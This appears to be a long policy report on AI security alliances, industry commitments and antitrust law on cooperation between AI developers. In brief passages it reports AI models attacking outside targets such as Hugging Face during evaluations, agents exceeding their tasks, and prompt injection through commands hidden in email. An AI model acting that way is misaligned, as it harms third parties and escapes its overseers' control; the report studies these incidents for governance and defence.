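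How much their absence affects SAFE depends on where an incident starts. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked outside targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In such cases the victim can see what happened on its own servers, but SAFE would need the developer to provide the prompts, the model's other actions and the test settings.

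SAFE would get much more information when an agent goes wrong at a customer. A bank that runs an agent in its own harness can record what the agent does, regardless of who made the model. Uber's monitoring system already covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. SAFE could learn a lot from such records about careless permissions, exposed passwords and missing alarms, and members could fix those problems themselves.

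The records would be less useful for explaining why a closed model exceeded its limits, and no customer could retrain it. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, told Muncaster that the major developers "need to be at the table", and that the industry also needs rules on liability for agents that exceed their task. Without the three companies, SAFE could still improve how organisations use agents, but it would be a poor way to correct the models.

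SAFE's basic design doesn't seem to rule them out. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three belong, has argued that many near misses fall below the threshold for formal incident reporting but can still matter for safety. A confidential exchange would suit such cases. If a developer could report to SAFE without joining the alliance, it could help other companies learn from its incidents without endorsing the campaign for open weights.

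### NVIDIA's interest in open models

NVIDIA profits from open models, even the ones it gives away, because every copy has to run on chips and NVIDIA sells more AI chips than any other company.

Suppose a company has $1 million a year to spend on AI. If it pays a closed developer, the developer might spend $600,000 on computing and keep the rest for research, staff and profit. With a free model, the company could spend most of the million on computing, though it would also need people to run the system. It might save the difference instead, but if cheaper AI led it to use more, chipmakers would gain.

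Who buys the hardware also matters. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and a large developer can bargain with several suppliers. Thousands of smaller companies running open models have much less bargaining power and usually buy or rent standard hardware. Cirrone (2026), in *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, describes NVIDIA as betting that open-source AI will drive its growth while major customers become competitors.

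The alliance maintains that openness also increases competition among chipmakers. It can, because a customer with the weights can move a model to another company's hardware. Intel and Amazon, which both make AI chips, have joined. But AMD, NVIDIA's closest rival in AI chips, was not on the October list, and members are building on NVIDIA's software. For example, Cisco's DefenseClaw, which controls what agents may do, runs on NVIDIA's OpenShell. Rivals can copy and adapt OpenShell because it is open source, but NVIDIA has a strong incentive to make it work best on its own chips.

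Owning Hugging Face would strengthen NVIDIA's position. On 3 September, NVIDIA agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models, according to NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. He promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need NVIDIA's chips to use it.

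That promise rules out the crudest abuse, but NVIDIA could still favour its chips more subtly, for example by making them the default or by displaying models that run well on them more prominently. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 28 October 2026). The deal would also give two of SAFE's five named drafters the same owner. One of them is the victim whose experience the alliance uses as its main example.

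None of this refutes the argument for open models. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 because it worked, and the Chinese company that makes it isn't on the alliance's list. But open models weaken the bargaining power of closed-model developers, and NVIDIA is likely to gain some of that power along with the defenders.

### What the move to the Linux Foundation changed

Some people who liked the project criticized NVIDIA's role in it. Alan Shimel, editor-in-chief of Techstrong, wrote soon after the launch that the project needed a neutral home. His colleague Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, called it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed an industry consortium.

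NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, five weeks after the launch and a day before announcing the Hugging Face purchase. Goodtech argues that the move defuses suspicions about NVIDIA's commercial dominance. The alliance's work now comes under the foundation's structure for collaborative projects, and new members join through the foundation. Vaughan-Nichols expects companies to contribute code and research more readily now that the alliance no longer looks like an NVIDIA project.

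The change was smaller in other respects. The Linux Foundation had been a founding partner and was already running the public comments on SAFE in August. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia founded Open Secure AI Alliance moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes the handover as formalising a role the foundation had already begun to play. The new host also does not reduce the members' reliance on NVIDIA's software.

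The foundation is also less neutral between open and closed models than between companies. It signed the July letter on open weights and argued for them on the day the alliance began. Even so, it is probably better placed than NVIDIA to bring Google, Anthropic and OpenAI into SAFE, because all three already work with it on Akrites.

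## Does a long member list spread decisions and work?

The Open Secure AI Alliance has had more than 120 members since August 2026, but the length of the list doesn't show how many of them make decisions or do any work. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is easier to judge because it is more than two years old and publishes its rules, the names of its officers and the credits for its papers. Dozens of organisations have a vote, but a much smaller group leads the project and writes the papers.

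### Who votes in CoSAI

CoSAI's host, OASIS Open, supplies staff and procedures but is not fully independent of the companies it serves. According to OASIS's *Board of Directors*, its directors have included Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Daniel Rohrer of NVIDIA and Sarah Liang of the consulting firm EY. All three also sit on CoSAI's governing board.

That board had 44 member organisations in November 2026, according to CoSAI's *Leadership Team*. Nine were premier sponsors: EY, Google, Humana, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal and Trend Micro. The other 35 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Huawei, four universities and many security start-ups.

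Google pays $70,000 a year in dues and a small start-up pays $2,600, but they get the same number of votes. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon together have five of the 44 seats, or 11 percent, compared with 43 percent of the seats on the five founding lists. If all five voted the same way, they would need 18 other organisations for a majority. IBM has a slight advantage because its subsidiary Red Hat also has a seat.

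CoSAI tells prospective members that sponsors use these votes to set the project's direction, appoint members of its technical committee and decide which documents to submit to international standards bodies such as ISO. Under OASIS's project rules, the board can narrow the scope of the work but not widen it.

Money may still give some sponsors more influence than others. A premier sponsor pays CoSAI as much as 27 of its smallest companies combined, so the project has a reason to keep its largest payers happy. Even so, four of the 11 premier sponsors that OASIS named in July 2025 (Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI, Snyk and Zscaler) were no longer on the board in any tier by November 2026. Protect AI's absence is explained by Palo Alto Networks having bought it. All four sell security products, and Trend Micro is now the only security vendor in the top tier.

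### Who holds the chairs

In July 2026, CoSAI listed David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as co-chairs of its governing board. J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic had chaired the technical steering committee since it formed in October 2024. All four companies helped found CoSAI. By November, the board's roster listed only Santos as a co-chair, and Amanda Walker represented Google.

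Cisco and Anthropic hold chairs without being premier sponsors, so a company doesn't have to pay the top rate to get one. The board's chairs also have limited formal power. They call meetings and run ballots, and a majority of the board can remove them at any time.

The steering committee probably has more influence than the governing board over what CoSAI publishes. According to OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024), the committee is responsible for technical direction, oversees releases and manages the workstreams, the groups that draft the papers. Only the governing board can approve a release, but it normally decides by consensus, on drafts the workstreams have already written. A company that wants to change a paper has a better chance while a workstream is drafting it than when it reaches the board.

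### What an organisation can do without paying

Anyone may comment on a draft or report an error. People who want to submit text or code must first sign a licence agreement, as must any employer they represent. The rules require technical discussion to take place on public tools, and the board must give contributors 14 days' notice before starting a vote on a release. Contributors can appeal to OASIS if the board shuts them out of a meeting.

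The only way to get a board vote without paying is through a steering committee, which sends one expert to the board. That expert's employer does not have to be a sponsor.

Non-payers can also get a place on the steering committee. In March 2025 the board voted unanimously to offer one to OWASP, a nonprofit community for software security. In *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's directors that it would be the first non-sponsor on the committee. CoSAI (2026) has since welcomed the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance to the committee. These organisations represent large communities, so including them lets a broader range of people influence drafts. But they needed an invitation from a board that the sponsors control.

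### Who wrote two of the papers

CoSAI released six main publications between September 2025 and May 2026. Their subjects include signing AI models so that users can detect tampering, responding to security incidents, giving agents verifiable identities, and dividing security responsibilities between suppliers and customers.

The credits of two CoSAI papers give a rough idea of who does the work. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) reviews existing security frameworks and concludes that they help identify risks but often leave organisations to work out the practical defences. *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

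The table counts each person once per paper, whether as a workstream leader, editor, contributor, reviewer or chair. It treats Red Hat as part of IBM and Wiz as separate from Google, as in the count of founding lists.

| Organisation | Defenders paper, July 2025 | MCP paper, January 2026 | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, with Red Hat | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Cisco | 2 | 2 | 4 |
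| Dell | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Trend Micro | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Amazon | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Adversa AI | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PayPal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Intel, NVIDIA, ProCap360, ServiceNow and Wiz | – | 1 each | 5 |
| No employer given | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **16** | **30** | **46** |

The 46 credits belong to 40 people, six of whom worked on both papers. Three of those six, LaBianca, Rao and Srinivasan, held chair positions in the project. The people with a stated employer came from 14 organisations, when CoSAI had more than 40 partners. The effective number of organisations, calculated from credits instead of seats, is about nine.

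Frontier developers did not dominate the writing. Anthropic, Google and Amazon have 12 writing credits between them, only two more than IBM alone. OpenAI and Microsoft have none, although both helped to found CoSAI.

The publicity for the MCP paper suggested wider participation than its credits show. In its announcement on 27 January 2026, OASIS wrote that the paper drew on contributions from across CoSAI's sponsors and partners, and it named all ten premier sponsors in the same sentence. Five of them, EY, Meta, Microsoft, Snyk and Zscaler, have nobody in the credits, and OASIS did not announce that Meta had joined until a week later. Anthropic has four people in the credits but was not named in that sentence because it isn't a premier sponsor.

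The paper is openly critical of MCP, even though Anthropic's part in a paper about its own protocol might look like a conflict of interest. It objects that authentication is optional and that the protocol has no built-in way to set detailed permissions. It also warns that a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, so it might carry out a command that an attacker hid in an email. If Anthropic tried to soften the criticism, it had little success.

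Two papers are a small sample, and a credited contributor may have written one comment or most of a chapter. CoSAI lists Rao and Srinivasan only as committee chairs on the MCP paper, so they may have written little of it. Microsoft and OpenAI may have worked on other publications.

Credits also leave out ready-made material that companies contribute. Google built its Secure AI Framework before CoSAI existed, and the CoSAI charter treated the two as separate in 2024. By November 2025, Google had donated the framework, according to OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). A donation like this can influence a project more than several authors can, because later contributors usually revise existing categories instead of inventing new ones.

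We know much less about how many organisations follow CoSAI's advice than about who writes it. The summary of its second year lists papers and new partners but not the number of users. CoSAI publishes its drafts and code on GitHub, where its most popular workstream had about 120 stars (a kind of bookmark) in July 2026. That is a modest number, though many readers probably download the finished papers without visiting GitHub.

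### A letter with more than 150 signatories

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported more than 100 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reported that the number later passed 150. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) called the list "unusually broad for a document of this kind" because it included banks and insurers as well as technology companies.

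The text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns that attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. It has requests for four groups:

- Every organisation should make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and check that the repairs work.
- Security companies and their technology partners should help operators of critical infrastructure to use AI defences, and should share what they know about threats.
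- Governments should pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or money, coordinate the response to attacks and speed up the expansion of trusted access programmes.
- Frontier AI companies should provide access to models, training, hands-on support and "significant funding".

None of these requests includes a date or an amount. A frontier developer could give $50,000 or $50 million and say in either case that it had provided significant funding. The signatories propose measuring progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work, but they set no targets and assign nobody to collect the figures. By comparison, Akrites requires each member to supply at least one engineer.

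A signatory also gets no say in what happens next, because the letter creates no organisation. The only decision left is whom to list as a signatory, and submissions are "subject to approval".

Some of the requests would also help the companies that signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programmes, and two months earlier the US government had restricted who could use their newest models. A call for governments to expand such programmes is in both companies' commercial interest, though the expansion would also help hospitals and water companies.

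Many signatories probably didn't have to change their plans to sign the letter. Peterson explained in *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that the security company Sophos had signed because it had long believed that openness makes the security community stronger. A company that already sells cyber defence can easily endorse a call for more of it. The signatures are good evidence that many kinds of organisation see the same danger, but they don't show how much any of them will spend on addressing it.

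### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Researchers have checked what companies did after signing two earlier sets of voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

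*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators. A company got one point for each indicator its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had only five months to act.

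Scores were lowest for the protection of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment, but its main text gives 22.9 percent. Only the lower figure fits the other results, because no company scored above 66.7 percent, and the average would have been 20.8 percent even if all five companies with nonzero scores had reached that level. Three of CoSAI's founders, Cohere, IBM and NVIDIA, were among those with zero. They may have protected their models well without disclosing it, because companies have good reasons to keep some security details private.

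The Frontier Model Forum's six members scored much higher than the ten other companies, averaging 74.4 percent compared with 40.7 percent. Every member scored higher than every non-member.

Only about a tenth of that gap comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues awarded one point, worth 3.3 percentage points, for taking part in a forum that shares information about risks, and companies earned it largely through the Frontier Model Forum.

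Selection bias is a more serious problem. The Forum admits only frontier developers that publish their approach to safety, and the White House commitments were written mainly for such companies, so members might have scored well on them without joining the Forum.

Eight of the 16 companies helped found CoSAI, and their scores average about 66 percent, compared with about 41 percent for the other eight. But CoSAI was five months old when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, and its board approved the defenders paper more than six months after that. CoSAI can hardly have caused a 25-point gap so quickly. Most of it must come from differences between the companies that joined and those that did not, and some of the Forum's larger gap probably has the same cause.

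A better test would follow the same companies over time. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, so researchers could score them before and after that date and compare the change with that of IBM and NVIDIA, which did not join. If Amazon and Meta improved much more, that would be stronger evidence that the Forum helped.

### What companies published after Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and in the months that followed, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. Each company was to explain which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not kept the promise by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

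The research organisation SaferAI assessed the 12 frameworks that did appear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores them on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent. The criteria are adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies' overall scores average 19 percent, with a median of 18. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8.

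These scores are much lower than those for the White House commitments, mainly because the standard was much higher. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for adequate public evidence, while Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with others that have managed dangerous technology for decades. Companies could still do better without inventing anything new, since one that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

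The Forum's members did better here too, averaging 24 percent against 14 percent for the other six companies. But the pattern is less consistent than in the White House study. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the members' lead, and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates outside the Forum, scored higher than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which may have made SaferAI's criteria easier to meet.

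Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, so a good score does not guarantee good conduct. They note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the document that would normally contain them. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

Several frameworks tie a company's precautions to what its competitors do, so if one developer relaxes a safeguard, others may feel free to do the same. A joint body could discourage this by getting its members to agree on minimum safeguards, but it could also make it easier for them to agree on weak ones.

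*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders can seldom tell whether a company follows its framework, and recommends regular reviews by independent experts. By the time it was written, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews. Until reviewers publish results, a careful company that writes little can score below one that breaks its detailed promises.

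Scores like these can show whether members of a consortium disclose and promise more than other companies do, and where even prominent members publish very little, such as on the protection of model weights. They cannot show whether membership made a company safer, and they don't cover private activity, such as a warning passed between two members of the Forum.

### What a weak group can start

A group that demands little of its members may still achieve something over time. Organisations that would refuse a strict obligation can join, learn what others are doing and take on more work later. The group can also make a practice seem normal, so companies that don't follow it have to explain why.

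Some CoSAI recruits have gone on to lead workstreams. Trend Micro joined as a premier sponsor after the coalition was founded, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro*. Its employee Josiah Hagen went on to lead the workstream that wrote the defenders paper, and Trend Micro had more people in that paper's credits than any other organisation. Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI, a small security company, reviewed the same paper in July 2025 and was one of the leaders of the workstream behind the MCP paper six months later.

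Across the two papers, 12 of the 43 credits with a known employer went to people from organisations that had not founded CoSAI, not counting Red Hat. Four of those 12 went to people from Dell, which isn't on the current board. This supports CoSAI's claim that outsiders can do substantial work.

Most recruits probably contribute less. EY, Protect AI and Zscaler became premier sponsors in the same announcement as Trend Micro, but neither paper credits anyone from those three companies. Their dues helped the project, but only Trend Micro visibly joined in the writing.

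Norms have spread most visibly in the labelling of AI-generated media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to an image, video or sound file. Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, eight developed models that produce such media, and six of those were on C2PA's steering committee. All six got full marks for the White House commitment on labelling. The other two, Apple and Stability AI, were not affiliated with C2PA, and neither got full marks.

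This is only a correlation, and one of the four indicators for labelling gave companies credit for working with standards bodies. Some of the six may have joined because they already intended to label their output. But C2PA gave them a specific method to adopt, and anyone can check whether a company uses it. The August letter contains no comparable method, so its signatories will find it harder to copy one another or to see which of them have done nothing.

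The Seoul commitments carried no penalty, but lawmakers later built on the frameworks that companies had published. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework.

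The California law makes the wording of the original promises more important. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A developer that promised only to consider a pause could keep developing without clearly breaking its framework, so the state would have little basis for a fine.

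## Does cooperation between rivals harm competition?

A letter without commitments, like the one OpenAI published in August 2026, poses little danger to competition. The danger grows as companies promise each other more, because an agreement that changes how rivals behave can also stop them from competing.

### The law on agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only to agreements between at least two separate companies. OpenAI doesn't violate Section 1 if it decides alone to hold back a model for a year, even if that hurts its customers, but OpenAI and Google may well violate it if they agree to hold back their models together.

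Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", because such agreements almost always harm customers. Price fixing is the standard example. Two chatbot companies that agreed to charge $20 a month could not defend themselves by showing that $20 was a fair price.

Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. The companies can reply that it also helped competition, for example by letting them offer a product that none of them could build alone. These cases are slower and much harder for plaintiffs to win, so the choice of method often decides the outcome.

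Congress has guaranteed case-by-case treatment for joint research ventures since 1984, and a 2004 law extended it to organisations that write technical standards. If these ventures and organisations notify the government of their work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses from them, instead of the usual three times that amount.

The 2004 law covers a standards organisation only if its procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, and it doesn't protect the companies that take part. *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) describes a cybersecurity dispute about the balance requirement. In 2018 NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and several of its members. NSS alleged that they had written standards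 that disadvantaged some testing firms, then refused to deal with firms that didn't comply.

Symantec, one of the members, asked the court to dismiss the claim that this was illegal per se, arguing that the 2004 law protected the organisation. The US Justice Department objected. According to NSS, most of the members were security companies and only a few were testers, so the organisation might not be balanced enough to qualify for that protection. NSS dropped the suit in December 2019, so the point was never decided at trial. An AI standards body with many developers and few auditors or customers would be open to the same objection.

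The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats and defences for security purposes, but it doesn't permit them to fix prices, organise boycotts or discuss their competitive plans. Congress wrote the act to expire on 30 September 2025, let it lapse, and then revived it only temporarily, so a company that relies on it has to check that it is in force on the day it shares information. Without the act, sharing is still usually lawful. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, said antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information.

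The European Union also bans anticompetitive agreements, under Article 101 of its founding treaty. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standards agreement normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can use it on fair terms. An agreement that misses one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but the Commission will examine its effects. All the large US developers sell in Europe, so an exemption from US law would not be enough to protect them.

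### How steel companies packed a standards meeting

Antitrust disputes over private safety standards go back decades. The most useful precedent for AI is *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case about electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through buildings.

In 1980 almost all electrical conduit was steel. Indian Head began to sell a plastic version, which it said was easier to bend and cheaper to install. To sell it widely, the company needed approval in the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the code, and many state and local governments adopt it as law. Many insurers refused to cover buildings that didn't follow it.

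One of the association's expert panels approved plastic conduit, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Allied Tube's 155 recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' memberships and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

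If all 230 recruits voted against plastic, it would have won by 390 to 164 without them. The recruits made up less than 1 percent of the association's members, but fewer than 800 members voted, so the association's size did not protect Indian Head.

The steel companies had a real safety argument, because scientists had grounds for concern that burning plastic conduit could release toxic fumes in high-rise buildings. The jury found that Allied Tube had acted at least partly because it believed plastic was unsafe, and that it had broken none of the association's rules. The jury still found it liable and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law triples.

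The trial judge threw out the verdict. Antitrust law allows companies to lobby a legislature for a law that hurts their rivals, and the judge thought influencing the code was much the same. The appeals court and the Supreme Court disagreed, because no government had given the association any authority and some of the people voting had a financial interest in keeping a competitor out. The Supreme Court ruled only on the immunity for lobbying and did not decide whether the steel companies had violated the Sherman Act. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

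### Open entry, balanced votes and published reasons

The justices wrote that private safety standards can have large benefits for competition if they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and if the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result. For an AI security body, this suggests checking who can join, who can win a vote, and whether the body publishes technical reasons that an outside expert could examine. A court would consider much more, but these three points are a good guide to where trouble is likely.

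Open entry lets a company such as Indian Head argue its case, but it also let the steel companies win, since anyone could join and vote. Open entry therefore needs some limit on how many votes one commercial interest can control.

ASTM International, a large standards organisation, limits producers' voting power on its technical committees by requiring that users, consumers and members with a general interest together have at least as many votes. The rule limits producers' influence less than it seems to. Robert Hamilton, a law professor cited by Contreras, observed that smaller working groups, drawn largely from industry, did much of ASTM's detailed drafting. CoSAI's equal board votes have the same weakness.

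Publishing reasons makes it harder to hide a commercial motive. The steel companies won with voters who gave no reasons. If the companies had needed to submit evidence about toxic fumes, the panel's experts could have answered it, perhaps by limiting plastic to low buildings from the start.

### Sharing threat data

Exchanging warnings about attacks restricts competition less than any other kind of cooperation between AI developers. When a member of the Frontier Model Forum tells the others about a jailbreak, they can make their own products safer without learning anything about that member's prices, and the companies continue to compete as before.

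A 1925 Supreme Court decision supports sharing even warnings about particular customers. The Court allowed cement manufacturers to tell one another about building contractors who were abusing their contracts to get more cement than they were entitled to. AI developers do something similar when they warn each other about accounts used to copy their models.

However, the exemption in the 2015 act may not cover all of these warnings. It excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service, and Bloomberg Law described the three companies' target as copying that violates their terms of service. The companies would have a better claim to the exemption if the copiers also used false identities or got around technical barriers. Otherwise, the companies would have to defend exchanging the warnings under the ordinary rule of reason, where they would still have a strong case.

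AI companies would face a greater antitrust risk if they agreed on how to treat suspicious accounts than if they only shared warnings about them. Suppose Anthropic warns five competitors about a suspicious customer and each decides for itself how to respond. The customer may lose some accounts, but nobody has agreed to refuse it service. If all six had promised to ban everyone on a common list, they would have organised a boycott. A legitimate research company listed by mistake could then lose access to most of the leading models in one day, with no competing supplier to turn to.

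Warnings about unreleased models can also weaken competition if they reveal release dates. If a developer tells its rivals in March that the model it will release in June can design dangerous viruses, they also learn its schedule. A rival that had been rushing to release in May might then decide it could wait. The developer could avoid this by describing only the danger and the test that revealed it.

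The Forum does poorly on open entry because it admits only frontier developers. A smaller company that never hears about a jailbreak will take longer to fix it, and its customers may conclude that only large developers are safe. The Forum could solve this by passing warnings to outsiders without making them members. Companies could also use a public channel, such as the planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the Department of Homeland Security would supervise.

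Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies sharing threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators had also tried to put an AI antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A permanent exemption would spare companies the uncertainty of a law that keeps expiring. But they don't need an exemption to share most warnings, and a loosely written one could also protect talks about products and release dates.

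### Choosing who gets a restricted model

Project Glasswing gave a small group of companies early access to a model that their competitors couldn't buy. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that this may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

Singh sees two risks. The first is that Glasswing's partners exchange technical data and best practices, which could lead them to behave alike in ways that shut out everyone else. The Justice Department has made clear that exchanging information can be illegal even if it doesn't lead to price fixing. The second is that a court could see Glasswing as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se. For example, Google could use the model to secure its browser, while companies with competing browsers could not. Those companies would then be more exposed than Google once attackers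 had similar models.

The second risk, a joint refusal to deal, requires several companies to agree to exclude somebody. Anthropic appears to have chosen the partners itself, and US law generally lets a company choose its own customers. Singh's argument would be much stronger if Google or CrowdStrike had asked Anthropic to keep a competitor out, or had joined only on that condition, but there is no public evidence that either did.

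Even a joint decision would not necessarily be illegal per se. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a stationery shop as automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed to compete. Mythos Preview may have come close to being something that some security firms needed to compete in the spring of 2026, but an excluded firm could still apply to OpenAI's programme.

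Singh's concern about a closed circle has also become less pressing. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic later changed its confidentiality rules to let partners share findings and best practices with outside security teams, regulators and the public. A browser maker outside Glasswing could then learn from Google's findings, though it still couldn't run the model.

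She is also sceptical of the safety reasons for the restriction. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it might be too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared didn't follow the model's release. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but there is far more evidence this time, including the flaws that Mythos Preview found and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the model.

Her remedy is a business review letter. A company describes a planned collaboration to the Justice Department, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department used expedited reviews to clear several joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicines. For Glasswing, the department could ask how long the exclusive access would last, whether the security reasons justified it, and whether the partners' practices might become a standard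 that kept out new companies.

Singh also proposes that the department check that partners use the model only to make systems more resilient, not to improve their commercial products. These uses would be hard to separate, because resilience is part of what CrowdStrike sells, and fixing any flaw in its own software also improves its product. A time limit on exclusive access would be easier to enforce.

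Of the three procedural checks, Anthropic now does best on open entry, because companies can apply for access under published criteria. Outsiders have no vote, and a single supplier has no legal duty to give them one. That would change if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on a common list of approved users. A security firm they both rejected would have lost access through a joint decision and would have good reason to demand an explanation and an appeal.

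### Agreeing to limit capability

An agreement to limit how capable models become restricts competition the most. Developers compete mainly by making their models more capable, so a shared limit would suppress the improvements customers pay for.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models together. Six days later four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

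*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes an antitrust suit whose plaintiffs rely heavily on public posts. Antitrust plaintiffs usually have to uncover a secret deal. Within about an hour of Dario Amodei's essay, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI then agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also cite a working group of company representatives that they say had met regularly since July.

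Altman's commitment is better evidence of an agreement than Musk's endorsement of an opinion, since people can share an opinion without promising to do anything. But what Altman's commitment shows depends on what the first step requires. If OpenAI promised to let outsiders test its models, that isn't a promise to make them less capable. The working group's records could be more important than any of the posts if they show what the companies discussed.

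The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, even though their subscription prices did not rise. They argue that they are paying the same price for a product that is improving more slowly than it would have under competition. Suppose a $20 monthly plan would have been worth $24 to a subscriber by next spring, but the agreement kept its value at $22. The subscriber would lose $2 a month, or $24 over a year, and could recover $72 in triple damages. To prove such a loss, the plaintiffs would have to show what the companies would have developed without the agreement. They concede that the agreement had not yet affected products when they sued, but say it had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models.

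As of 3 October, none of the companies had responded to the complaint, and the court had not approved a class of subscribers. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December.

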